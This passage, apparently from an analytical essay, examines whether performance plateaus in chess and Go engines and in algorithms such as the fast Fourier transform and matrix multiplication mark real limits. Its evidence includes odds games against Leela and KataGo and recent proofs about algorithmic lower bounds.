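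An unofficial tournament between Stockfish versions in early 2026 showed much less progress, with version 18 rated only 3 points above version 17 and a margin of error of 5 points on each rating. Nearly three quarters of the games ended in draws. Each version played 1,176 games, compared with 3,000 or more in Pohl's test.

The measured improvement from version 16 to version 18 depends heavily on the test. It was 20 points at the Computer Chess Index's middle speed, 38 at its fastest and 44 at its slowest. It was 64 in Pohl's long games, and the official gains add up to as much as 92, more than four times the lowest figure.

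A rating's level varies as much as its slope. According to the Stockfish team's FAQ, Stockfish 15.1 passed 4,000 on some lists, while the Computer Chess Index rates it 3,596 at the index's middle speed.

### Felten's forecast

In the January 2018 Princeton CITP essay that derives a finite rating for perfect play, Ed Felten also wrote that chess programs' ratings seemed "likely to flatline within a few years". The programs had been gaining about 50 points a year, and he estimated that the best were 100 to 200 points below perfect play.

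Stockfish 9 came out a few weeks later. Over the eight years from then to version 18, Stockfish gained 470, 338 and 268 points at the three speeds in the Computer Chess Index, or 59, 42 and 34 points a year. Even the lowest of these rates is two thirds of the rate that Felten expected to end by about 2020. Progress was fastest in 2020 and 2021, when he expected the curve to be levelling off.

A version of the forecast did come true later. Stockfish has barely improved at the index's middle speed since 2022, and someone who saw only those results could reasonably say it had flatlined a few years late. At the other two speeds, it has kept improving, but more slowly. Pohl's unbalanced openings show gains of about 30 points a year, and the official figures show up to 42. Progress in chess has continued, though it has slowed since 2022 on every measure that covers both periods in comparable games.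 Only the balanced 60-second games make it look nearly over.

Felten expected a plateau because the best programs were already close to perfect play. The game pairs make this doubtful for Stockfish at short time limits. In the index's 60-second games, version 14 was rated 277 points above version 8, the official release when Felten wrote, yet it still made costly mistakes in at least 38% of the pairs it played from balanced openings. A program running for hours on championship hardware would make fewer, but we can't determine how many fewer from these figures. They also don't weaken Felten's mathematical argument, since perfect play may have a finite rating higher than 3,600.

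Whether a high draw rate reflects a ceiling on the task depends on how the task is defined. Draws are part of chess, and a player who can always draw from the usual starting position has arguably mastered the game. If the task is to get the best result from a balanced opening against another top engine, there may be little left to gain, and the draw rate reflects a task ceiling as well as a weakness of the test. But if the task is to find the right move in any position, results from unbalanced openings show that the engines of 2021 had plenty of room to improve and that later engines have made some of that improvement.

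### Equal results with unequal thinking time

Testers can also compare two engines without relying on Elo at all, by giving the weaker one more time until the match is even. The Stockfish team did this with versions 14 and 17. In games with 10 seconds per player, version 14 needed about six times as long as version 17 to keep up. When version 17 had 60 seconds, the team estimated that version 14 would need about 16 times as long. (It tested up to eight times, and version 17 was still slightly ahead.)

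Over the same change from 10 to 60 seconds, version 17's lead over version 14 from balanced openings fell from 108 Elo points to 72. The lead shrank because the share of tied pairs rose from 45% to 62%. By pairs won, version 14 did worse in the slower games, winning 131 compared with 616 in the faster ones, although a rating chart would make it look as though it was catching up. With unbalanced openings, the lead stayed almost the same, at 165 and 164 points.

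The increase from six to 16 times doesn't prove that the newer version's advantage grew, because extra time may help an engine less when it already has plenty. But the results do show that a small Elo gap can be misleading. When version 14 had eight times as long as the newer version in the slower games, the gap from balanced openings was only 7 points, so the two programs would look nearly equal from the ratings alone.

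A flat rating from balanced openings therefore shows that new versions gain few extra points in ordinary games against their rivals, but their moves may still be improving. Ratings from unbalanced openings would eventually flatten too, since two perfect players would tie every pair of games from any starting position. Stockfish 19 and its predecessor still win pairs from each other, so both still make mistakes.

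## Handicap games and skill that even games do not show

Unbalanced openings give one side a small advantage, and the two engines take turns having it. A handicap, which chess players call odds, is much larger and always favours the weaker player. In chess, the stronger player starts without a knight, a rook or the queen. In Go, the weaker player puts two or more stones on the board before the stronger one moves. An even match between a top engine and a human shows little except that the engine wins. If testers increase the handicap until the match is close, they learn how large an advantage the engine's extra skill can overcome.

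### The best result against a flawless opponent and a fallible one

A player who starts without a queen will almost certainly lose to an opponent who makes no mistakes. Retrograde analysis of the starting position would give the best result anyone could get against such an opponent. Against an opponent who makes mistakes, the ceiling is the highest average score that any strategy could achieve, which may be far above zero.

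Let v be the number of points a position is worth under perfect play, and let e be the highest average score anyone could achieve from it against a particular opponent. Then e is at least v, because perfect play guarantees v against any opponent. To calculate e, one would work backwards from the end of the game as before, but on the opponent's turns one would average over all the replies, weighted by how likely this opponent is to choose each, instead of assuming the best reply.

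Suppose White is losing and has two moves. After the first, every reply wins for Black. After the second, only one reply wins and the rest lead to a draw, and Black finds the winning reply 70% of the time. Both moves are worth 0 under perfect play, so a perfect player has no reason to prefer either. But against this opponent, the second move is worth at least 0.3 × ½, or 0.15 points. The nine men's morris program that ranks drawn positions by difficulty uses the same idea, but here the position is already lost.

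Brunetti and Kaufman (2024), in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, disagree about a real choice of this kind. Black could give up a rook, or move the king and allow a forced checkmate that begins with a sacrifice. Alex Brunetti preferred giving up the rook, which at least avoids immediate mate. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster and engine developer, preferred the king move. He argued that losing the rook would be much like resigning, while even a grandmaster might miss the mate.

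The ceiling against a fallible opponent depends on who the opponent is and how long they have to think. An engine could reach the ceiling of perfect play and still be far below this one.

### titotal's experiment with Stockfish

*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (June 2023) describes games that the blogger titotal played against Stockfish at various odds to find out how much extra material would make up for a very large difference in skill. titotal's estimated rating was about 1,100, well over 2,000 points below the engine's. titotal could beat Stockfish with an extra queen, but with an extra rook needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to win. In the winning game, titotal traded off most of the pieces and reached an endgame in which each side had a knight and titotal had two extra pawns.

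titotal concluded that a large enough material advantage lets a player beat a far more skilled opponent. The post was also about whether a superhuman AI could defeat a humanity with far greater resources, a question that depends on much more than chess.

Commenters on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* objected that Stockfish was a poor test of what skill can do. Its developers train and tune it for ordinary games, with little or no training on games it starts without a queen. It also chooses its moves on the assumption that the opponent will find the best replies. Because it can't search to the end of the game, it still ranks a small disadvantage above a large one when it is losing. But its search doesn't favor a trap that a strong engine would avoid, even if a 1,100-rated player would fall into it almost every time.

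One commenter said that when Stockfish is losing in endgame practice, its king often runs away from the action because this delays checkmate by as many moves as possible. This makes the game easier for a human who has no idea how to force the mate, since the king is no longer there to defend.

titotal's rook win fits this objection. A player with extra material usually benefits from even trades, and Stockfish allowed them. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, explains the principle with numbers: it is better to be behind by nine units of material to eight than by five to four. Kaufman thinks a player giving odds should avoid even trades against any opponent, including another engine.

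Titotal's games show how much material a 1,100-rated player needs against an engine built for even games. They show only the minimum that a stronger or better-adapted engine could achieve from the same position.

### How an engine can search for an opponent's mistakes

Leela Chess Zero's developers have since made versions specifically for odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes retraining Leela's network on knight-odds games against an engine that imitates strong human players. The retrained version then played without a knight in an unofficial online match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes per player plus ten seconds per move. It won 14 games, drew two and lost two. The best previous results at this speed came from Komodo Dragon, which won three games, drew eight and lost ten over three matches with grandmasters. Leela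 scored 83% and Komodo Dragon 33%, though they faced different opponents.

The developers also changed the search. Leela's ordinary search adds one position at a time to its tree and returns most often to the moves that have worked out best for the side making them, so the longer it runs, the more it concentrates on the opponent's strongest replies. This is sensible in an even game, but from a lost position the search mostly finds that every move loses.

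*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) introduced a search that treats the two players differently. It examines the engine's own moves as before, but once it has looked at one of the opponent's choices a set number of times, it stops updating how often it tries each reply. If by then it has tried a natural-looking capture six times and the only good reply four times, it will keep trying the capture 60% of the time, even if a deeper search would show that the capture is a blunder. The simulated opponent's replies therefore still reflect a shallow search, while the engine looks further ahead.

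Joshi compared the two kinds of search in queen-odds games against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, Leela's win rate at queen odds peaked at about 35%, then fell when it searched more than about 800 positions. A search that made a different assumption about the opponent more than tripled the win rate at 20,000 positions. According to Joshi, the new search also added about 150 rating points against people online. Someone who saw only the results from ordinary search might have concluded that 35% was Leela's limit.

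These results help separate the two complaints about Stockfish. Only the search changed between the columns, so lack of practice with missing pieces can't explain the difference. Assuming perfect replies hurt the results by itself. Training may still matter, since Leela's retrained network already did very well in Lenderman's match, which took place before search-contempt.

### Leela's results against strong players

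On 29 November 2025, 19 players at the Jerusalem chess club played Leela at classical speed, with 90 minutes per player plus 30 seconds per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that 17 of them, with official ratings from about 1,900 to 2,463, played at rook odds. The organisers offered prize money for wins and draws. Leela played at blitz speed on two home computers, with up to 12 games at a time sharing one graphics card.

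Leela won 18 of the 31 rook-odds games, drew eight and lost five, scoring 71% of the points. Its opponents' average rating was 2,166. Under the Elo formula, a 71% score corresponds to a lead of 155 points, so Leela performed like a player rated 2,321. This probably understates its strength a little, because 12 of the 17 players were aged 12 to 23, and young players often improve faster than their ratings rise.

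The table compares this with Leela's other results at rook odds and with the few two-knight games in Jerusalem:

| Handicap | Human's time | Opponents | Leela's wins, draws and losses | Performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 39, 11, 9 | 2,909 |
| Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | Jerusalem players | 18, 8, 5 | 2,321 |
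| Two knights | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | Jerusalem players | 1, 3, 1 | 1,743 |

The grandmasters had an average rating of 2,714. One of them, Hikaru Nakamura, lost a blitz match at knight odds by 14 to 2 and then another at rook odds by 9.5 to 4.5, according to Kaufman. Nakamura had expected the extra rook to make a bigger difference.

The two-knight result is much weaker, but it comes from only five games. Three were against underrated players aged 12 or 13, and one draw resulted from a computer crash. Counting that game as a win would raise the performance rating only to 1,813. The Leela Chess Zero team suspects that an established adult player would need a rating of about 2,000 to break even.

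Beating Leela at rook odds takes very accurate play. In Jerusalem, every human who won a rook-odds game scored at least 97% for accuracy, as measured by the chess site Lichess using Stockfish, and some players lost with scores of 90–92%. The humans who won simplified the position into a winning endgame. Leela won its games by keeping the position complicated until the opponent overlooked something.

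A public challenge in 2026 tested a still larger handicap, with Leela starting without its queen and its opponent without one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games. Players began with three minutes each and no extra time per move. After 300 games, Leela had scored more than 86% against grandmasters and international masters (the title just below grandmaster), so Kaufman allowed one extra second per move.

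More than 400 further games followed before Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2,700, won the prize. He finished 20 to 14 ahead despite a losing record on the first day. The next best player, the international master Felix Xie, lost 32 to 25, and nobody else came close to breaking even. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, which is a lot to play in three minutes, even with an extra queen for a knight.

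These figures come from the people who run Leela's odds programs, and many of the blitz opponents volunteered for casual games. The Jerusalem event is better evidence because the players had money at stake and plenty of time. It also gives reason to doubt that Leela can beat every player at rook odds. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that, at classical speed, a player rated about 2,400 would break even at rook odds, and one rated about 2,600 at knight odds.

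### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

Go has a finer scale of handicaps than chess, because adding one stone changes the game less than removing a major piece. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, took a two-stone handicap in a three-game match against KataGo. Before the match, he said that an even game against today's programs was impossible to win (이, 2026, *“2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결*). He thought three stones would favour him and two were worth trying.

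Shin lost the first game badly after what 강 (2026) describes in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* as an unexpected early move. He won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, taking the match 2–1. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), people in the Go world had thought a single win would be a success, and KataGo had previously dominated professionals at two stones.

The time limits strongly favoured Shin. He had five hours per game, followed by a 30-second countdown, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) adds that KataGo had to stop calculating during Shin's turns. The second game took 299 moves and about four hours and 50 minutes. KataGo made 150 of those moves, so it used at most 50 minutes, which leaves about four hours for Shin, nearly five times as long.

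KataGo's hardware was strong but not exceptional. 김 (2026), in *신진서, 최강 바둑 AI '카타고'에 2연승…역전 우승*, reports that it ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a consumer model from 2020. With more computing power or more time per move, it might have done better.

The size of the handicap in points is less clear. 羊城晚报 puts two stones at about 17 points. 观察者网 says that Shin began the final game 18.5 points ahead with a 99% chance of winning, but 김 describes the 18.5 points as compensation awarded to KataGo. Compensation that large would have cancelled most or all of the stones' benefit, so 观察者网's account is much more plausible. If it is right, KataGo made up 7 points in the final game and lost by 11.5.

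The 99% figure makes more sense as an estimate for two players of KataGo's strength, because a human can still find such a position hard to win against a much stronger player. KataGo won the first game from the same two-stone start, and 김 notes that Shin briefly reached 99% in both of the first two games before losing control.

Shin played much like the humans who beat Leela. In the second game, he chose a long opening sequence that settled a large part of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. In the third, he avoided complicated fights and concentrated on securing territory. He said it had been hard to give up his usual style and play defensively. He also thought KataGo's search for perfect moves could be a weakness, because it doesn't take risks when it is behind.

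KataGo gets some training for unequal games. Its main developer explains in a comment on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* that in some practice games one side gets up to eight times as much search as the other, and both sides are given this information. The side with more search learns to favour positions where its opponent is likely to go wrong, and the other learns to keep the game simple. Some practice games also start with handicap stones. The developer calls this training "relatively minor". Players can also set KataGo to treat its opponent as much weaker, but it's unclear whether the match organisers used that setting.

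Three games are too few to settle how large a handicap KataGo can give. If Shin had a 25% chance of winning each game, he would have had about a 16% chance of winning at least two of the three. If he had a 10% chance in each, that figure would be about 3%, so KataGo was probably not overwhelmingly superior under these conditions. Another commenter on titotal's post thought, from experience, that KataGo on consumer hardware could give the best players three or four stones and have an even game. That estimate seems too high for games in which the human has five hours, but it may be closer for fast games.

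### What handicap could a perfect Go player give?

Go players were guessing at the distance to perfect play long before programs became superhuman. Myers (2005), in *Statistical measures of ideal pro strength*, starts from a passage in Bruce Wilcox's book *EZ-GO*, which says that most estimates put God, meaning a perfect player, three ranks (about three handicap stones) above the top professionals. According to the book, one professional would need four stones to bet their life on a game against God.

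Three stones is supposed to make the game even, while someone whose life is at stake wants to be almost sure of winning. The professional's answer therefore doesn't mean that a perfect player could win half its games while giving four stones.

Myers tried to estimate the gap between professionals and perfect play from professionals' post-game analysis. If that analysis finds a clear win for the loser in half of all lost games, a player who always found those wins would score 75% instead of 50%. If a one-stone advantage in strength gives 67% and a two-stone advantage 83%, then 75% is worth about 1.5 stones. Myers guessed that a perfect player's lead over professionals is three times as large, or 4.5 stones. No evidence supports the multiplier of three, and another player in the discussion, Dave Sigaty, doubted that commentators find a clear missed win nearly so often.

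If a perfect player could give a top professional three stones and KataGo can't quite give two, KataGo is more than one stone below perfection. But this inference is weak. The three-stone estimate is old, and Korean professionals now train with KataGo, so Shin is probably stronger than the players the estimate described. Shin also had far more time than his opponent, and KataGo's networks have kept improving.

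The term "God's play" is also ambiguous. With two handicap stones on the board, perfect play by Black presumably wins whatever White does, so strictly perfect play doesn't determine White's move. A player who tried to lose by as few points as possible would have a reason to choose between moves, but might still lose games that a better judge of human weaknesses would win. Beating Shin at the largest possible handicap would require both superb play and a good model of Shin's mistakes.

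### How much material skill can overcome

The rook-odds games show how often strong players still make mistakes that cost them a win. Nobody has proved that starting with an extra rook wins by force, but it very probably does. If so, a human who fails to win must have made at least one mistake that changed the result. Humans failed to win 26 of the 31 rook-odds games in Jerusalem (84%) and 50 of the 59 blitz games against grandmasters (85%). Some of the best players in the world, with about three minutes each, failed to win about as often as players rated almost 550 points lower did with 90 minutes.

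Draws compress ratings from even games, which makes progress among top engines look small, but Leela's odds programs have been improving. The Leela Chess Zero project reports that its rook-odds network had not improved for a year, but that changes to the search had brought large and rapid progress. The project expects the odds programs to keep improving much faster than is possible in standard chess. So a flat rating in even games is poor evidence that an engine can no longer improve against people.

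Some of that gain comes from a different skill than the one an ordinary rating measures. Joshi found that when the search is set up for a weaker opponent, it favours moves that work against weak players but may be objectively bad, and the overall quality of play falls. An engine can therefore improve its results against humans by departing from perfect play. Progress in odds games doesn't show that there is as much room left for finding objectively better moves.

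Even a very skilful player can give away only so much material and still win. Felten's argument about flawless games applies here too. If a human starts from a winning position and has a chance q of making no result-changing mistake, no opponent can average more than 1 − q. The stronger player can lower q by creating harder problems, but a large enough disadvantage in material leaves them few problems to create, and a player with only a king can't beat a king and queen.

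That limit is hard to predict. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* valued a pawn at about 200 Elo points and concluded that a grandmaster rated 2,500 should reliably crush AlphaZero if AlphaZero started without its queen. If a queen is worth nine pawns, this rule lowers AlphaZero's rating from about 3,500 to 1,700. But the Leela Chess Zero project reports that in blitz, a human needs close to international master strength just to break even with Leela at queen odds, which suggests that the rule is wrong by hundreds of points. At classical speed, the paper's conclusion is probably right, since a player rated 2,400 breaks even with Leela at rook odds, a smaller handicap.

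Thinking time strongly affects q, and therefore the amount of material that skill is worth. Leela's performance at rook odds was almost 600 points lower in Jerusalem than in blitz against grandmasters. The Leela Chess Zero project puts the usual difference in quality between human blitz and classical play at about 500 points, so time may be somewhat more valuable in odds games. The comparison is rough because the opponents were different. Against titled players alone, Leela's performance in Jerusalem was 2,417, which reduces the difference to about 490. Even a little extra time helped the human players in the queen-for-knight challenge, where the project found that Leela performed over 100 points better at the faster time limits than when players had three minutes plus one second per move.

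## Plateaus that ended when the method changed

Leela's queen-odds games are a small example of a method ceiling, the best performance that one technique can reach. Searching more positions could not raise the win rate above about 35%, but a different kind of search did.

A method ceiling is defined only relative to a range of computing power. A chess program with a crude evaluation would still play perfectly if it had time to search every line to the end of the game. Let P(m, C) be the best performance that method m achieves with computing power C. The method ceiling is the level at which P(m, C) flattens out over the range of C that is feasible in practice. The task ceiling depends on neither m nor C. If every program on record uses method m, one can estimate the method ceiling from their results but not the task ceiling.

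Typically, a technique brings quick gains, the gains shrink, and then a different technique produces a jump. Before the jump, the plateau looks much like a task ceiling. Developers try many small changes, and most don't help. The best programs rely on the same ideas, so they make similar mistakes and seldom exploit each other's.

### Go before and after AlphaGo

The search methods that worked in chess did badly in Go, partly because a player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and partly because nobody could write a good rule for scoring an unfinished position. In 2006, programmers got around the scoring problem with Monte Carlo tree search, which scores a position by playing it out to the end many times with quick, partly random moves and counting how often each side wins. It runs more of these playouts on moves that have done well so far, so it searches the promising lines most deeply.

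Handicap games against professionals show how far this took computer Go:

| Year | Program | Professional | Handicap at which the program won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan | nine stones |
| 2012 | Zen | Takemiya Masaki | four stones |
| 2013 | Crazy Stone | Ishida Yoshio | four stones |
| 2014 | Crazy Stone | Yoda Norimoto | four stones |
| 2016 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol | none |

The handicap fell by five stones in four years and then stayed at four stones. These results come from single games against different opponents, except for AlphaGo's five-game match, so they are only a rough guide. But people in the field also expected slow progress. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, guessed in 2014 that programs might need another ten years to beat the best professionals without a handicap, but AlphaGo did it in less than two.

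Playouts are unreliable in fights where only one move works. Suppose a group of stones is safe as long as its owner finds the one correct reply to each of three threats. A professional sees these replies and counts the group as safe. If the owner finds each reply half the time in the playouts, the group survives only one time in eight. Running a million playouts instead of a thousand reduces the random error in this estimate from about one percentage point to 0.03, but the estimate stays near 12.5% when the true figure is 100%. The program can correct this by extending its search to cover the whole fight. But when there are several fights on the board, the moves can be played in so many orders that the search rarely gets deep enough in any of them. Faster computers therefore helped less than one might expect.

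AlphaGo kept the tree search but added two neural networks. DeepMind trained one to suggest moves, using about 30 million positions from strong players' games, and the other to estimate who was winning, using games AlphaGo had played against itself. To evaluate a position, AlphaGo averaged the second network's estimate with the result of a playout. Running on one machine, it won 494 of 495 even games against the other leading programs. It also won 77% of games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen when it gave them four stones, the handicap those programs had needed against professionals. AlphaGo used eight graphics processors and its rivals used none, so some of the gain may have come from hardware.

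Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, writes that DeepMind built AlphaGo from fairly standard components, most of them familiar to students in an undergraduate reinforcement learning class. Other teams could have combined them earlier, but none did.

In 2017, DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero without the playouts or the human games. Its single network started from random play and learned only by playing itself. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, using four of Google's AI chips instead of 48. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to imitate human players. That network predicted human moves better but played worse, so learning from people had become a limit on how well the program could play.

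The plateau before 2016 is an imperfect parallel for today's chess engines. Professionals were still much stronger than the Go programs, so the plateau was clearly not the limit of Go. For Stockfish, we have no stronger player to show how much room is left. AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo is a closer parallel in one respect, because AlphaGo had already beaten one of the world's best players, but AlphaGo was too new to have reached a plateau.

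### KataGo's switch to transformers

KataGo, which is based on AlphaZero's approach, has been training in public since November 2020 on volunteers' computers. The updates on its training site describe many changes of method. In January 2023, a redesigned network was about as strong as the largest existing ones but faster to run. In March 2026, an outside contributor found a way to learn more from largely the same games. The contributor used a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's numbers during training, and released a strong new network trained mostly on KataGo's existing public data.

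KataGo's largest design change came on 29 July 2026, when its developers released the first official version that supports transformers. Transformers relate distant parts of the board more directly than convolutional networks do, and the developers described the new networks as "stronger and more efficient than all the prior models". The project began using transformers to generate training games in late August. In September, the developers reported that training problems were probably making the new networks weaker than they should be.

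The developers announced the switch without an Elo figure, and KataGo's public ratings are a poor way to measure the gain. They compare networks that search the same number of positions, which favours networks that take longer over each one. The ratings site estimates that doubling the speed adds about 150 to 250 Elo points, so a network that runs half as fast has to be that much stronger at equal positions to play as well in the same amount of time. When the Go analysis service AI Sensei moved its servers to the strongest transformer and kept the number of playouts the same, it reported much stronger analysis at essentially the same speed, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. However, AI Sensei sells this analysis and gave no measurements.

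KataGo's networks of the older design were still getting stronger in the spring of 2026, so the transformers did not end a long plateau. They do show that the older design was not the best use of the available computing power. Leela Chess Zero switched to transformers earlier. In *Lc0 Blog Post*, a chess forum user replying to smatovic said that a transformer was 270 Elo points stronger than an older Leela network, but that Leela was still only fifth in a computer championship because engines running on ordinary processors had gained even more.

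### A small network inside Stockfish

Stockfish's handwritten evaluation was a long formula with terms for features such as material, king safety and pawn structure. In December 2017, AlphaZero beat Stockfish 8 with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second. Some people thought the match settings were unfair to Stockfish, but the result suggested that a neural network could evaluate positions much better than the formula. AlphaZero's kind of network was too slow for Stockfish, which relies on evaluating millions of positions per second on an ordinary processor.

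The solution came from shogi, or Japanese chess, for which Yu Nasu designed a network called NNUE in 2018. In the version that Stockfish adopted, each side has about 41,000 yes-or-no inputs, one for each placement of that side's king and another piece, such as "king on g1, enemy knight on f5". No more than 30 can be "yes" at once. For each "yes", the first layer adds a list of 256 numbers to that side's running total, and a few very small layers then turn both sides' totals into a score.

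Most moves change only a couple of inputs. If a knight moves from f5 to d4, Stockfish subtracts the list for the old square and adds the list for the new one. This takes 512 operations for each side, although the first layer contains about 10.5 million numbers. Stockfish rebuilds a side's total only when that side's king moves. The network is still slower than the old formula, so Stockfish searches fewer positions per second, but it evaluates them more accurately and plays better overall.

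Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, was the first official version to use the network. It gained about 90 to 170 rating points over version 11, depending on the test conditions, which is equal to between two and five years of progress at the earlier rate. Ratings were already rising before 2020, so the network did not end a plateau, but extrapolating the earlier trend would not have predicted the jump.

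The team trained the first networks on scores from Stockfish's own searches, which used the handwritten formula, so the new engine's chess knowledge came from the old one. The network learned to estimate without searching what the formula could find only by searching ahead, and Stockfish could then search further using these better estimates. Later networks also learned from a rival program, Leela, whose open data the Stockfish team calls "essential" for training them.

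### Sixty years at n log n

For some algorithmic tasks, mathematicians can prove where the ceiling is. The Fourier transform breaks a signal, such as a sound recording, into its component frequencies. If the recording has N samples, each of the N results depends on all of them, so the obvious method takes about N² steps. The fast Fourier transform, which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965, splits the samples into two halves, transforms each half and combines the results in about N further steps. Splitting the halves repeatedly takes log₂ N rounds, or about N log₂ N steps in total. For a million samples, this cuts the work from a trillion steps to about 20 million.

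For the next sixty years, researchers made the method faster only by constant factors. Multiplying whole numbers, which uses Fourier transforms, seemed to be approaching the same limit. The best method of 1971 took about n log n log log n steps for numbers with n binary digits. Martin Fürer improved on this slightly in 2007, and David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reduced it to n log n in a paper published in 2021. Each improvement was smaller than the last, and the final formula was simple. Harvey (2026) writes in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* that n log n was widely believed to be the best possible.

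On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that beat n log n for both problems. The improvement was tiny. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the new Fourier running time as n times log n to the power 0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's". For multiplication, the power was 1 − 2^−182. Ignoring constant factors, this would halve the work only for numbers with 2^(2^(2^182)) digits. *Faster Fourier Transform* (Cook, 2026) describes the old method as beaten in "some VERY theoretical sense". *What AI math is like* (Vitalik, 2026) calls most of the recent AI-discovered algorithms "galactic", computer scientists' word for algorithms that are faster only at sizes nobody will ever need.

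Harvey nevertheless considers the multiplication result an enormous advance. The saving grows as a fixed power of log n, and any such power, however small, eventually outgrows the savings from the 2007 and 2021 improvements. The result also showed that n log n is not the limit.

The much larger improvement came seven weeks later, on 24 November, when OpenAI proved that about N times the square root of log N steps are enough for the Fourier transform, and that no method can do substantially better. The proof concerns linear circuits, the standard way to count the steps in such calculations. Each gate in a linear circuit counts as one step: it takes two available values, multiplies each by a constant and adds the results (Maier, 2026, *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*). More exactly, the transform needs at least a constant times N × (log N)^(1/2) gates, and N × (log N)^(1/2 + ε) gates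 are enough for any positive ε, up to a constant.

The faster method handles many signals together. It predicts almost all of the results with a polynomial whose degree grows only as the square root of the number of operations it replaces, and then corrects the rest. To prove the lower bound, OpenAI's model showed that if a smaller circuit existed, the transform's table of coefficients could be split into a very simple table and one with few non-zero entries. It then proved that no such split exists.

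For a million samples, the square root of log N is about 4.5, so the number of steps could fall from 20 million to 4.5 million at best. Maier doubts that anyone will see even this saving in practice, because the constants may be huge and real programs spend much of their time moving data in memory.

### Limits people believed and limits they proved

People had some good reasons to believe in the n log n limit for the Fourier transform. Besides sixty years without a better method, they had a proof by Jacques Morgenstern from 1973, which applied to circuits whose constants are never larger than one. The proof keeps track of the largest determinant that the circuit's values can form (a determinant measures how much a calculation stretches volumes). It starts at 1, and each gate can at most double it. The determinant of the Fourier transform has size N^(N/2), so a circuit with s gates must satisfy

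2^s ≥ N^(N/2), which means s ≥ (N/2) × log N

For a million samples, this gives at least ten million gates. Morgenstern's theorem still holds, and the November circuits do better only because they use constants larger than one, which allow a gate to more than double the determinant. The theorem set a ceiling for one class of methods, which was easy to mistake for a ceiling on the task.

OpenAI's lower bound holds for any constants and any arrangement of gates, even if the circuit feeds values back into itself or its output contains certain kinds of error. It covers only machines that form weighted sums, and it limits the number of gates, not the running time. Within this linear-circuit model, a more intelligent designer couldn't beat the bound. A long period without progress can't give the same assurance that a task has a ceiling, because only the bound is proved.

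Multiplying two n × n matrices, which are square tables of numbers, takes about n³ steps when done directly. Volker Strassen reduced this to n^2.81 in 1969, and later researchers made slower and slower progress, lowering the exponent to about 2.371 by 2024. Many of them thought it could eventually fall to 2, and Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident of this. In October, OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that three mathematicians then showed that this kind of argument could not get below 9/4. That made 9/4 a method ceiling. In November, OpenAI proved that no other method can get below 9/4 either, so it is also the task ceiling.

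So experts expected too little improvement in the Fourier transform and too much in matrix multiplication. In both cases they had a long record of slow progress, but they couldn't tell from it where the limit was.

Some supposed limits in computer science rested on another unproved belief, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve certain logic problems must grow exponentially with their size. According to Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026), the hypothesis supported many claims about which other problems are too hard to solve quickly. OpenAI disproved it in October 2026, so researchers will have to re-examine those claims.

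### Plateaus that have held

Go, Stockfish and the Fourier transform are in this section because their records jumped. Protein structure prediction, which improved little for years before 2018, would have been included for the same reason. Hardly anyone writes about a plateau that continues, so a collection of famous examples will make breakthroughs look more common than they are.

Sorting is an example of a plateau that held. There are n! possible orders for n items, and each comparison can rule out half of the remaining orders at best. Any method that works by comparing items therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, or about 18.5 million for a million items. Merge sort, which John von Neumann described in 1945, needs at most about 19 million. Later methods could not have reduced the number of comparisons by more than about 3%, although programmers have made sorting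 faster in other ways. Programs have also reached the limit in checkers and Othello, where they can follow proofs that guarantee a draw.

Go on a small 9×9 board may be close to its limit too, though nobody has proved it. KataGo's opening books are databases of the best moves early in the game. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that much more analysis made them about 70% larger. The great majority of opening lines that had looked like draws still did, but some variations changed a lot, mostly ones that started with less favoured moves. We would expect stable results after so much extra search near a task ceiling, but KataGo did all the analysis and could have kept repeating its own mistakes.

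To estimate what share of plateaus break, a researcher would have to choose the cases before knowing how they turned out. They could pick a date, say January 2010, and list every task with a good public record whose best result had improved by less than a set amount over the previous five years. They would then count how many had a jump of a set size within the next ten years. Tasks where the best result already matched a proved limit should go in a separate group, since those plateaus can't break.

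The share of plateaus found to have broken would depend on how long the researcher waited. If 5% of the unbroken plateaus broke each year, 40% would have broken after ten years and 79% after thirty. If some were at unrecognised task ceilings, the total would level off below 100%, and that level would be an estimate of the share that can break. It would take a long time to tell these two cases apart, because a plateau that will break later looks the same until then as one at a task ceiling.

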